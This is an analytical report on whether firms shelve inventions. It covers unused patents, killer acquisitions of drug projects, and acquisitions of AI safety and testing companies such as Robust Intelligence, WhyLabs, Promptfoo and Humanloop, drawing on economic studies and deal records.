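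Argente and colleagues also used an economic model to estimate the share of patents that are "strategic", meaning that they deter competitors without leading to a product. They estimated 61.6% for an average firm and 83.5% for the largest. These figures are far higher than the 26.3% that Torrisi and colleagues classed as unused and blocking, but I put less weight on them because they depend on the model's assumptions about why firms patent. The abstract of the 2023 version gives the average figure. The abstract of a later version (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025) keeps the findings about firm size, revenue and deterrence but gives no estimate of the strategic share.

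### Evidence that leaving patents unused is costly

Some firms that leave inventions unused may be making a mistake. *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization* (Harford, He and Qiu, 2026) compared the text of firms' patents with their product announcements from 2002 to 2022, and counted a patent as used if its text was unusually similar to that of one of the firm's new products. Firms that used more of their recent patents did better afterwards. A typical difference in use (one standard deviation) was associated with about 30% more new products the next year and market share growth about one percentage point higher over the following three years.

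Successful firms may find it easier to launch products, so Harford and colleagues also looked at changes in patent use that came from technology trends outside the firm and its product markets. The relationship held for these changes too. It was stronger in competitive markets, which fits the theory that a firm facing rivals has less to gain from protecting its old product.

Their cautionary example is Kodak, whose engineers patented a digital camera in the late 1970s. Managers kept it off the market because they feared it would cut into film sales, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012. If this account of the motive is right, Kodak is a clear example of a firm shelving a technique for commercial reasons. Shelving the camera did not stop competitors from developing their own, and a patent filed in 1977 could not have kept them away much beyond the late 1990s.

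Harford and colleagues provide good evidence that using patents pays on average, but they don't show that a firm would gain from using all of its idle patents. The benefit in their data came mostly from the most valuable patents, and a safety technique that customers don't notice would probably not be among them.

### What the law allows

American law did not always clearly allow an owner to leave a patent unused. In 1886 a federal judge, Blodgett, held that an owner had to use a patent or let others use it on reasonable terms. The U.S. Supreme Court set the opposite rule in *Continental Paper Bag Co. v. Eastern Paper Bag Co.* (1908). Eastern had acquired a patent on a machine for making self-opening paper bags but never built the machine for commercial use. When Continental used a similar machine, Eastern sued and won a permanent injunction ordering it to stop. The Supreme Court upheld the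 injunction because the right to exclude others doesn't depend on the owner's own use, according to LexPlug's summary of the case.

In an opinion available on the legal database vLex, a dissenting appeals court judge had agreed that Continental infringed the patent but would have refused the injunction. The judge thought Eastern was deliberately withholding the invention from the public and that a court shouldn't help it do so.

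The issue returned in *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe* (1945). A lower court had denied a company a patent on part of a machine, believing that the company meant to misuse the patent or leave the invention unused. The Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to four, finding that the record didn't establish any such intention. Justice Rutledge, who dissented, pointed out that the trial court had never heard evidence about an intent to suppress the invention, so the company's motive was never tested.

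The 1908 rule still protects an owner that doesn't use its patent, but since *eBay v. MercExchange* in 2006, American courts no longer grant an injunction automatically when they find infringement. An owner with no product to protect may receive only money.

### Whether owners should have to license

Under compulsory licensing, a court or government makes a patent owner let others use the invention for a fee. Supporters argue that society gives the owner a monopoly to get new products, and gets nothing if the owner neither uses the invention nor lets anyone else use it. If the invention would prevent injuries, many of those injuries will keep happening until the patent expires.

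The main objection to compulsory licensing is that many unused inventions need years of further investment. Torrisi and colleagues note that a patent on an early invention gives its owner the option of developing it later, and that compulsory licensing would destroy the value of this option. Firms might then do less early research. Britain and Germany allow compulsory licences, but the conditions are so hard to meet that they are rarely practical.

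A gentler alternative is the licence of right, in which an owner volunteers to license anyone for reasonable compensation in exchange for lower renewal fees. In Germany, owners do this for about 6% of granted applications, and for 10% to 20% of patents in electrical engineering. This can help owners find users for sleeping patents, but it won't do much about deliberate blocking, because an owner that wants to keep competitors out has no reason to volunteer. According to Kellogg Insight, Argente and colleagues suggest that patent offices could require a working prototype, or evidence that the owner is bringing the invention to market. This would also cover blocking patents, but it would be hard on inventors who can't yet afford to build anything.

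A licence for a safety invention helps only if another firm wants to sell the safer product. If the product protects people other than its buyers, there may be no such firm.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

Patent offices granted 107,279 AI patents worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). This total includes every kind of AI invention and owner, so it doesn't show how often AI developers patent safety techniques. That frequency remains unknown, so it can't support a conclusion about shelving.

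Matching patents to products would probably not show whether AI developers leave safety patents unused. Harford and colleagues left out patents on processes, and Argente and colleagues found that process patents had no relation to new products. Many safety techniques are processes, such as a way of preparing training data. A developer could use one in every model it sells without any sign of it in the product descriptions.

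If AI resembles other information technology, unused blocking patents should be less common in AI than in medicine. Torrisi and colleagues found that information technology patents were more likely than pharmaceutical patents to be used commercially, and less likely to be left unused to block competitors. A drug depends on few patents, so a firm can protect it by patenting close substitutes too. Software combines many inventions with different owners, and firms often want patents to bargain with when they need each other's permission.

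Patents are also a poor fit for AI safety training methods. The owner has to publish the method, so a patent can't bury it. The owner would then struggle to detect copying, because outsiders can't see how a rival trained its model. Secrecy avoids both problems and doesn't expire, but it gives the developer no rights against someone who discovers the same method independently. Employees who leave can also take the secret with them. About 22% of the European inventors in the first PatVal survey had changed employer since the invention.

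Secrecy can be more effective when outsiders lack computing power and access to the model. Bengio and colleagues' point about internal systems implies that outsiders can't check whether a technique works on a developer's most capable model. But they can do a good deal of safety work without that access. Xie and colleagues developed their safety training on a small open model, and Elangovan and colleagues checked a chatbot's replies from the user's browser. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying written safety policies, for anyone to download and run. These examples make it doubtful that developers could keep a whole class of safety techniques to themselves, although a method that works only on the largest models would be easier to hide.

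A developer needs none of these barriers to keep a technique out of its own product. Only the developer can retrain its chatbot or change how the chatbot selects words, so it can leave a technique unused even if the method is public and unpatented. A compulsory licence would then achieve little, because competitors could already copy the method but still couldn't install it in the developer's chatbot.

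## Drug projects dropped after acquisitions

Economists have tested the theory of killer acquisitions mainly on drugs because drug records, unlike most patent records, often show when a firm stopped working on a project and how far it had got. Commercial databases combine public trial registers with company announcements, patent filings and regulators' reports, and they classify each drug early on by the disease it is meant to treat and how it works. Researchers can therefore tell, years before a drug goes on sale, that it might compete with one of the buyer's.

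The record also continues after a project changes owners, so researchers can compare acquired drugs with similar ones whose owners stayed independent. For example, the biotech company Domantis began work on an antibody called Dom-0800 in 2005, and researchers can still follow the project after GlaxoSmithKline bought Domantis in 2006.

### Buyers continue fewer projects that compete with their own

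Cunningham and colleagues used such a database to test their model. The version they published in 2021 covers 16,015 projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects went through an acquisition.

They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or a project for the same disease that worked in the same way. Two blood-pressure drugs that both block calcium channels overlap, but a calcium blocker and a beta blocker don't. They kept the definition narrow because patients often take drugs for the same disease together, and such drugs may help each other's sales. Of the acquired projects, 23% overlapped with something the buyer had, and another 27% were for the same disease but worked differently.

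Companies rarely announce dropping a drug. Only 14% of the projects had a reported termination, although earlier research implies that more than 80% of drug projects end without reaching the market. Cunningham and colleagues therefore checked whether each project showed any sign of development each year, such as a new trial or patent application. They measured how much this activity changed after an acquisition, and whether it changed more for overlapping projects than for others. They controlled for each project's earlier record, age, disease and mechanism.

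The average project had a 19.9% chance of showing activity in any given year. The estimated chance was 17.5% after a purchase without overlap and 13.4% after a purchase with overlap, which is 23.4% lower than without overlap. Before the purchase, the two groups had looked similar.

Most of the difference came from projects that stopped immediately and permanently. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no activity after the sale. Among projects that continued, overlap had no detectable effect, so there was no sign that buyers deliberately slowed them down.

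Drug development fell only slightly after acquisitions in which the buyer had no overlapping drugs. This gives little reason to expect AI developers to buy makers of safety filters in order to shut them down.

### Where the drop was largest

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether competition weakens the motive to end a project by comparing markets with more and fewer than about two drugs of the same type already on sale. Overlapping projects were 36% less likely than other acquired projects to show activity in the less competitive markets, but no less likely in the more competitive ones. The evidence for this difference is statistically weak in the yearly data but stronger for projects that stopped permanently.

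There is weaker evidence that an approaching patent expiry also reduces the motive. In one version of the analysis, buyers whose patents had less than five years left were much more likely to continue overlapping projects, but another version showed no such effect. Both used a fairly small sample.

The most suggestive result is that purchases with overlap, unlike those without, were unusually common just below the price threshold for reporting a deal to the American authorities. For purchases of small drug companies, the usual threshold was $200 million in 2000, and it has changed every year since.

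The projects in these deals also did worse. By June 2017, owners had discontinued 94.6% of the projects bought for up to 5% less than the threshold and launched 1.8%, compared with 83.3% and 9.1% of those bought for up to 5% more. A price difference of a few per cent shouldn't affect a drug's prospects this much, and Cunningham and colleagues found no significant difference around an invented threshold of $150 million.

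This pattern is hard to explain unless some buyers set prices to avoid review. But a buyer that meant to develop an overlapping drug would also want to avoid review, which can take months and end in a lawsuit. The comparison of outcomes also includes deals without overlap, so it doesn't directly show that the deals bunched below the threshold were the ones after which buyers dropped drug projects.

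### How the estimate of 5.3% to 7.4% works

To turn the lower rate of development into a number of killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that purchases with overlap are of two kinds. In one, the buyer intends to end the project and never develops it. In the other, the buyer behaves as it would without overlap and has the usual 17.5% chance of activity. If n is the share of killer acquisitions, then

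13.4% = n × 0% + (1 − n) × 17.5%

and n is 23.4%. Overlapping projects make up 22.7% of all acquired projects, and 23.4% of 22.7% is 5.3%. If the innocent buyers instead resemble owners that were never bought, with a 19.9% chance of activity, the result is 7.4%. At 856 acquisitions a year, this comes to between 46 and 63 killer acquisitions. A different calculation, using only the projects that stopped for good, gives at least 29.

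Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate conservative because a buyer that already works on similar drugs should be better than others at developing one, which would partly mask the effect of dropping projects to avoid competition. But the estimate is too high if buyers drop overlapping projects more often than other projects for reasons unrelated to competition.

The estimate of 5.3% to 7.4% is also less precise than it looks, because the range reflects only the choice between two assumptions. The underlying gap of 4.1 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9. Applying the 95% confidence interval for that gap to the first calculation gives a range of about 0.5% to 10% of acquisitions. The data are therefore stronger evidence that killer acquisitions happen than for any particular estimate of how common they are.

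### The European Commission's search for individual deals

A statistical estimate of this kind doesn't identify which deals were killer acquisitions. The European Commission asked Lear, an economic consultancy, to look for them one by one. Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post evaluation*, started with every pharmaceutical deal they could find from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research partnerships as well as purchases of whole companies. They then narrowed the list in steps:

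| Step | Deals left |
|---|---|
| All deals found | 6,315 |
| Enough public information to tell which drugs the deal affected | 3,193 |
| Two drugs for the same disease that worked in the same way | 240 |
| At least one of the overlapping projects stopped afterwards | 183 |
| No apparent technical or clinical reason for stopping | 92 |
| Not cleared by a manual check | 89 |

A project counted as stopped if the trial register listed it as stopped, if it had been inactive for at least two years and never resumed, or if the owner had moved it to a different disease. Removing cases with an ordinary explanation, such as a badly designed trial or one that couldn't recruit enough patients, reduced the number from 183 to 92.

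The team manually checked only 55% of the 92 deals and removed three more because the supposedly abandoned drugs were still in development. The other deals it checked mostly stayed on the list because the evidence was inconclusive. The remaining 89 also include some that the team did not examine closely.

The results differ a good deal by type of deal. The percentages below are shares of the deals with overlap, before the manual check.

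| Type of deal | Share with an unexplained ending | Deals left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 54% | 17 |
| Research agreements | 43% | 37 |
| Purchases of particular assets | 33% | 4 |
| Licences | 27% | 26 |
| Other | – | 5 |

Mergers and acquisitions have the highest share, which fits the theory, since the buyer gets full control of both drugs. Research agreements are the most numerous deals but the hardest to interpret. Their terms are usually secret, so Buccirossi and colleagues couldn't tell whether either partner had gained the power to stop the other's project. A non-exclusive licence wouldn't normally give the buyer that power, and only 12 of the 26 licences were exclusive. Those 12, together with the acquisitions and asset purchases, make 33 deals over five years in which the buyer probably had enough control to end a competing project.

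### Why the statistical model couldn't pick out suspicious deals

Buccirossi and colleagues hoped to give competition authorities a way to spot dangerous deals in advance. They used a method called LASSO, which starts with many possible warning signs and keeps only those most useful for prediction. The signs included how far each drug had got in development and how many competitors it had.

The model selected 53 discontinued projects in 19 deals. For mergers and acquisitions, it identified a single combination of features: one drug already on sale, another in phase 2, and no more than three competitors. That combination plausibly describes a killer acquisition, but when the team reviewed the cases by hand, those with the warning signs were as varied and uncertain as those without.

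The model had no confirmed killer acquisitions to learn from. It compared projects that seemed to have been dropped for business reasons with projects that had continued or had stopped for apparently scientific reasons. At best, it could learn to identify dropped projects with no public explanation, and in those cases the company may simply not have published its reasons.

Further searching was rarely conclusive, because public documents often didn't show whether two drugs were really alternatives for the same patients or whether doctors would use one after the other had failed. They seldom showed whether the buyer would have dropped the project anyway, or how competition had changed as a result. Buccirossi and colleagues concluded that an authority would normally need the companies' internal documents to judge a deal. They also suggested a register of deals to help authorities find the ones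 worth investigating.

The search could also have missed killer acquisitions. It left out projects that hadn't reached human trials, drugs that treated the same disease in a different way, and projects that were delayed but later resumed. Almost half the original deals were excluded because there was too little information about them.

### Why 37% and 5.3% to 7.4% are different measurements

The 89 deals are 37% of the 240 with overlap. Paul Weiss' *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the 37% as the share of all pharmaceutical transactions that could involve killer acquisitions, but the 89 deals are only 2.8% of the 3,193 with usable information.

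The figure from Cunningham and colleagues is a share of all acquired projects, whether or not they overlap. Among overlapping projects, their two assumptions imply that 23% to 33% were killer acquisitions. That is closer to the 37% from Buccirossi and colleagues, but the two studies still count different things. Suppose that 30 of every 100 overlapping projects stop without explanation after a deal, as do 25 of every 100 other projects. The method of Buccirossi and colleagues would leave 30 deals for further scrutiny. A comparison like Cunningham and colleagues' would attribute only the extra 5 to overlap.

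The 37% is therefore the share of deals with overlap that are suspected killer acquisitions. The true share could be lower, but it could also be higher if some of the projects that ended with a scientific explanation were in fact dropped to prevent competition, or if the search missed some cases.

### Innocent reasons to drop an overlapping project

A buyer with two similar drugs may see no point in paying to develop both. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues, 2025) cites an average cost of $255 million for phase 3 trials, in 2013 dollars. If the drugs would treat the same patients equally well, dropping one saves a lot of money and may do patients little harm.

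Cunningham and colleagues tested part of this explanation by looking at start-ups that had only one drug, where the buyer couldn't have been choosing the best of several purchased projects. The fall in development was larger for these companies. The buyer could still have compared the start-up's drug with its own and kept the better one. But the savings from avoiding duplicate trials should be just as attractive in crowded markets, where the study found no fall in development.

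The efficient and anticompetitive explanations are also hard to separate, because the replacement effect is part of why a second drug looks like a waste of money to the buyer. Cunningham and colleagues accept that dropping a close copy doesn't necessarily make society worse off, since the copy might mainly move profit from one seller to another. In their model, though, buyers have little reason to drop projects in those cases.

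There is good evidence that owners were not generally selling off projects they had lost faith in. If they had been, a high termination rate afterwards would not be evidence about the buyers' motives. A firm with a similar drug should be harder to fool than other buyers, and so should pay less for a weak project. Cunningham and colleagues found that such firms did not pay significantly less, at least where prices were public. The projects' activity before the sale didn't suggest that they were failing either. This evidence is less conclusive about any one drug, because a project can appear active until its trial results arrive.

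Another possible explanation is that buyers want the staff or the technology. Only 22% of the inventors at the purchased companies later worked for the buyer, and those who did filed about 30% fewer patents than before. The buyer's later drugs were no more chemically similar to the abandoned ones than its earlier drugs had been. This explanation therefore has little support in the pharmaceutical industry, although it may fit software better, where a company's value depends more on its people.

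### Evidence that acquisitions can help

Many start-ups couldn't take a drug to market alone. Al-Chanati and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Cornerstone Research, followed 33,099 projects begun between 1995 and 2024. Of the acquired projects, 7.7% reached the US market, compared with 3.9% of the rest. After adjusting for differences between the projects and the firms behind them, the figures were 5.9% and 3.9%. The gap was proportionally larger for drugs that American regulators had marked for faster review because they might meet a serious need.

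Their explanation is that large companies supply money and experience. Consistent with this, a small firm's project was more likely to reach the market if the buyer had already launched a drug. But buyers may have picked projects that had better prospects for reasons the data don't capture.

This result is compatible with killer acquisitions, because acquired projects can still do better on average if buyers improve the chances of most projects and end a few that compete with their own. The main comparison doesn't separate acquisitions where the buyer had a competing project from those where it didn't, so it can't show how often buyers end competing projects. The result is evidence against the view that acquisitions in general threaten new drugs.

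Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, more directly challenge the idea that buyers drop projects to protect their own drugs. They tracked 1,345 diabetes projects and found 157 changes of ownership. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they found that early projects stopped more often after a purchase. But the worst results came when the buyer had never worked on diabetes drugs. These buyers had no diabetes drug to protect, so there must have been another cause, such as inexperience.

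The best results came from buyers that, under the theory, might be expected to shelve projects. They already sold diabetes drugs and had a project that worked in the same way as the purchased one, with very similar patents. They were less likely to end the purchased project than companies that kept their projects were to end theirs, and the purchased projects led to more new patents. Malek and colleagues think the two research teams learned from each other.

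The diabetes researchers caution that only two of their projects are directly comparable with those of Cunningham and colleagues, whose study they say concerns overlap with drugs already on sale. But that study also counted overlap with the buyer's unfinished projects, so the disagreement may be wider than the diabetes researchers suggest. The diabetes study is much smaller, with 157 cases divided into several groups. It gives reason to doubt that overlap always leads to termination, but it doesn't overturn the average result across all diseases.

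### Whether the prospect of a sale pays for new projects

Investors put money into drug start-ups partly because a larger company may buy them. According to figures cited by Al-Chanati and colleagues, 24% of the biotech start-ups backed by venture capital between 2005 and 2015 were acquired, 21% went public and 55% shut down. Stopping all acquisitions would remove one of the two good outcomes for investors, and some drug projects would never start.

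A ban on killer acquisitions alone would have a smaller effect. More than three quarters of the acquired projects in the study by Cunningham and colleagues went to companies without a narrow overlap, so founders would still have had other buyers. They might have got a lower price, because a firm protecting its existing sales can afford to pay more than others.

That higher price encourages new research only if the start-up gets some of the extra money. It may also encourage the wrong research. If the buyers who pay the most are those protecting a successful drug, a founder can do well by making a near copy of it, even though patients would gain more from a new kind of treatment. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that paying for projects that never reach patients is the best way to encourage research. No one has measured how many drugs exist only because their founders hoped for such a sale.

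### Why most drug projects end

Many drug projects also fail without any acquisition. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance that a drug entering phase 1 will win approval at 6.7%. Many projects would therefore stop after a purchase even if every buyer did its best to develop them.

Companies usually drop drug projects for scientific reasons. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of research and attributed 77% of failures in human trials to biological causes, such as a drug that was unsafe or didn't work. The remaining 23% includes strategic and economic decisions as well as failures with no stated reason. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and a high biological share supports their argument that animal tests predict human results badly. But Harrison found nearly the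 same share in an earlier count. Of 174 failures from 2013 to 2015 with a stated reason, 52% were for lack of efficacy, 24% for safety, 15% for strategic reasons and 6% for commercial ones, according to *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*.

Studies of individual trials find a larger role for business reasons. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells research software, analysed 3,180 phase 2 and phase 3 trials that ended early between 2013 and 2023. The share of trials ending early doubled from 11% to 22%, and business reasons, including mergers and changes of priority, overtook lack of efficacy as the main cause. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* reports that, of 312 discontinued trials in China, 26.9% ended because of a commercial or strategic decision and 22.4% because the drug didn't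 work.

The two kinds of study disagree partly because one counts failed drugs and the other counts trials that stopped early. If a trial runs to its planned end and shows that the drug is useless, the drug has failed for scientific reasons, but the trial won't appear in a list of those that stopped early. A company can also stop one trial and continue testing the drug in another. Studies of failed drugs are therefore the better guide to why projects end, and they suggest that business reasons account for roughly a fifth of cases.

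"Business reasons" also include much more than protecting an older product. According to *Drug repurposing*, a review of why companies abandon drugs, the cancer drug Thymitaq was "clearly active" in studies, but its developer, Agouron, judged that it didn't improve on other treatments enough to justify the investment. An independent company with no competing product could easily have made the same decision.

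The stated reasons aren't reliable either. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons given for stopping 28,561 trials. The most common was a shortage of patients, at 37%. They then checked whether each drug had genetic support, meaning a known link between the gene it targeted and the disease. As expected, this support was weakest for trials that stopped because the drug didn't seem to work. But it was also unusually weak for trials that stopped for business reasons or a lack of patients. It was not unusually weak for trials that stopped because of COVID-19.

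This suggests that some companies give a business reason when they have also lost confidence in the science. If so, the unexplained endings that Buccirossi and colleagues found probably include some ordinary scientific failures. Companies could also give a scientific reason for a commercial decision. Many give no reason. In *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials*, 52 of the 92 discontinued drugs had none listed.

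The estimates of Cunningham and colleagues imply that killer acquisitions end between 1.3% and 1.8% of all drug projects. The great majority of projects fail for other reasons, and most of the 46 to 63 that killer acquisitions end each year would probably have failed anyway. If each had the same chance of approval as the average drug entering phase 1, between three and four a year would have been approved. The true number would be lower if many were still at the laboratory stage, and higher if buyers target the most promising competitors. Losing a few drugs a year could still matter a great deal to patients, particularly if one of them would have been safer than the drug it would have competed with.

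## Acquisitions of software and AI safety companies

Software projects have no clinical trial records, so economists who study purchases by technology firms usually have to check whether the product stayed on the market. Most of the products were discontinued, but few of the purchases look like killer acquisitions.

### How often buyers discontinue the product

*Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examines 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. Half were about four years old or younger. By September 2019, the buyers had discontinued 60% of the products, usually within a year of the purchase. Another 27% were still running, and the status of the other 13% was unclear. Apple had discontinued 79% of its purchases and Microsoft 50%.

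The rate was similar for mobile apps. *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021) started with 203 purchases by the same five firms between late 2015 and late 2019. It matched 54 apps from these deals to Google Play Store records, and half of these apps later disappeared. The surviving apps tended to become free but request more access to users' personal data.

Affeldt and Kesler mainly studied competing apps, comparing those similar to an app that a large firm had just bought with those similar to an app that a large firm would buy later. After a purchase, the chance that a competing app received an update in a given quarter fell by 2.8 percentage points. Developers moved some of their work to apps in other markets, and fewer new apps appeared in the affected ones. A purchase may therefore slow innovation even if the buyer keeps the product. These results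 don't show why the buyers closed half of the apps they bought, or how many of the deals were killer acquisitions.

### How many of the deals could be killer acquisitions

The abstract of *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2020), an early version of Gautier and Lamesch's paper, reports that just one of the 175 deals could be a killer acquisition. The published version drops this claim. It explains that the data can't show whether a buyer wanted the technology or wanted to remove a competitor, and it calls for closer scrutiny of such deals.

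*Killer acquisitions in digital markets may be more hype than reality* still cites the original figure of about 1 in 175 for digital markets and attributes it to the published paper. It compares this rate with 5.3% to 7.4% for drugs, which makes killer acquisitions in software look much rarer than the published evidence can support.

A later screen is more informative. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, classified 327 purchases that the same five firms made from 2015 to 2021:

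| What happened to the product | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued under its own name and website | 61 | 19% |
| Moved into one of the buyer's products | 38 | 12% |
| Disappeared without an announcement | 156 | 48% |
| Buyer announced its closure | 43 | 13% |
| Unknown | 29 | 9% |

Bottan and Gautier then looked for announced closures that came soon after the purchase and where the buyer had a similar product of its own. They found six in the same calendar year as the purchase and three in the following year. These nine deals were 2.8% of the total, and Bottan and Gautier call such cases relatively rare.

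The true number of killer acquisitions could be higher or lower than nine. Some of the nine buyers may have had no use for two similar products. But the screen leaves out the 156 products that disappeared without an announcement, more than three times the number of announced closures. Slow closures also count as less suspicious under the screen. For example, Apple bought Fleetsmith, which helped companies manage their Apple devices, in 2020 and closed it two years later. Apple suggested its own comparable service to Fleetsmith's customers as one alternative.

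### Why a discontinued brand is weak evidence

A drug is a specific substance that has to pass its own trials, so if the buyer stops developing it, patients normally don't get it in another form. A company that buys software can copy the useful code into its own product and then take down the old website. The brand is gone, but more people may be using the technology than before.

In 2021, Microsoft bought Peer5, which made tools for streaming video to large audiences, to improve its video-calling product, Teams. It now offers the technology under a Microsoft name. Bottan and Gautier could trace the product and counted it as integrated, but they couldn't always tell what happened to a product after an acquisition. Google bought Moodstocks and Eyefluence for its work on virtual and augmented reality, and both companies' products disappeared, although their staff and technology reportedly went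 into Google's projects.

Staff matter more in software acquisitions than in drug acquisitions, where Cunningham and colleagues found that few inventors from the acquired companies went on to work for the buyer. A buyer that wants a software company's engineers may have no interest in the product they were building, and the engineers can rebuild the product's best features elsewhere.

Gautier and Lamesch found that buyers were about 20 percentage points more likely to discontinue a product if it belonged to the buyer's main line of business. The theory of killer acquisitions predicts this, because it requires the buyer's and target's businesses to overlap. But firms are also most likely to absorb new technology into products they already sell, which would produce the same pattern.

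Big Tech firms discontinue the AI products they acquire especially often. *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) reports that the five firms had discontinued 46 of the 56 AI products they acquired between 2015 and 2021, or 82%, compared with 61% for their acquisitions in general. Bottan and Gautier think this is probably because the buyers wanted the underlying technology more than the products, or because AI companies in this period were more likely to fail. The sample covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show what happens to safety tools.

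### Who has bought AI safety companies

Companies that test, filter or monitor AI models have become regular takeover targets. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that 13 of the 426 deals it tracked in 2025 involved AI companies, up from 8 the year before. Not all of these companies sold safety tools. Six purchases or hiring deals from 2024 to 2026 did involve such tools:

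| Company | Buyer | Date | What it sold | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | September 2024 | Automated attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, and a filter for AI applications | Became the core of Cisco's AI security product |
| WhyLabs | Apple | January 2025 | Monitoring and guardrails for AI models | Commercial service closed, code released for free use |
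| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | Scanning, testing and live protection of AI models | Joined the buyer's AI security product, free tools still listed in December 2025 |
| Humanloop | Anthropic (staff only) | August 2025 | Tools for evaluating and managing AI applications | Platform closed in September 2025 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Automated tests of AI applications | OpenAI planned to add it to its business platform and continue the free tool |
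| Portkey | Palo Alto Networks | May 2026 | A gateway for monitoring and controlling AI agents | Joined the buyer's AI security product |

Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are security vendors, so they earn more when customers buy more protection. They don't depend on sales of a chatbot that a strict filter might make less popular.

Cisco used Robust Intelligence's work after buying the company. It completed the purchase on 24 September 2024, according to *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (Cisco, 2024). Less than four months later, Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense, a product for protecting companies' AI applications, and it describes Robust Intelligence's work as foundational to the product. Robust Intelligence's team also formed a research group, Foundation AI, which released a free model for security work in April 2025, according to Cisco's announcement that month. Cisco therefore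 trains AI models too, but these are security tools, and a better safety filter wouldn't threaten their sales.

Palo Alto Networks (2025) said Protect AI's technology and staff would be a central part of Prisma AIRS, its AI security product. After the sale, Protect AI still listed free tools for scanning models and securing applications. Palo Alto Networks (2026) also added Portkey to Prisma AIRS.

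Security vendors can have a different reason to end a project they acquire, because the start-up's scanner may compete with one they already sell. Ending the project would leave customers with fewer security products to choose from. But the vendor would be protecting its security business, and it would still want AI developers' customers to use filters.

### Purchases by AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple all train AI models, so they could in principle have a model to protect. Their three deals had quite different outcomes.

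Promptfoo's software tests AI applications by sending them large numbers of hostile or awkward requests and checking the responses. It can find out, for example, whether an attacker could trick a customer-service chatbot into revealing private data. OpenAI (2026) said it would build this testing into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and would continue to develop Promptfoo's open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it by then. OpenAI has a plausible reason to keep the product, since businesses are more willing to pay for AI agents they can test.

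WhyLabs's software remained available after the company closed. WhyLabs had sold guardrails that limited what AI models did and a service that monitored the models for problems, such as a drop in accuracy. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition* reports that the founders took AI-related jobs at Apple and that WhyLabs released its platform as open source. Neither company answered GeekWire's questions about the deal. Cankurt's *WhyLabs* lists two of the company's monitoring tools as still available in April 2026. A buyer trying to suppress a technique would be unlikely to let the company give it away, although free code is less useful to a customer that relied on WhyLabs to run the service.

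Humanloop comes closest to the pattern of a killer acquisition. Businesses used its platform to test and improve applications built on AI models. In August 2025 its three founders and several engineers and researchers joined Anthropic, which did not acquire the company's assets or intellectual property, according to *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025). Humanloop (2025) told customers to export their data before 8 September, when it would close the platform and make all the data permanently inaccessible.

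In an earlier email, which a customer posted in BillinghamJ's thread *Tell HN* on the forum Hacker News, Humanloop said it had decided to close its platform as part of the process of being acquired. It didn't explain whether Anthropic had asked for this or whether the founders couldn't run the platform while working elsewhere.

### Whether the companies still serve their owners' competitors

A testing company is more useful if it can test every developer's models. A developer that buys one may be tempted to provide poor support for rivals' models or to test its own models less strictly.

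Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting a wide range of providers, and it seems to have done so at first. An August 2026 version of a profile by the research firm Sacra lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several other companies alongside OpenAI. The free version supports all of these providers, and its licence lets other programmers copy and change the code. OpenAI could stop maintaining the tool or weaken its tests, but it couldn't take back the versions already released. Users can also inspect the free version for changes that favour OpenAI.

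Competitors may also stop cooperating with a company after a rival buys it. SpaceX, which belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies that also develops AI models, bought the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI then announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed to end access on 12 November 2026, saying it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Cursor isn't a safety company, but a tester owned by one developer could lose access to other developers' models in the same way.

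The other two deals affected rivals differently. Apple's competitors can run WhyLabs' free code themselves, but Humanloop's platform shut down for all customers, including those that built on Anthropic's models.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Anthropic's deal with Humanloop resembles a type of deal now common in AI, in which a large firm hires most of a start-up's staff. The large firm often also licenses the start-up's technology, and the start-up continues to exist on paper. If everyone who understood a project leaves, the project can end even though the new employer never bought it.

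Microsoft made the best-known deal of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection, which ran the chatbot Pi. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company but shifted to selling AI services to businesses.

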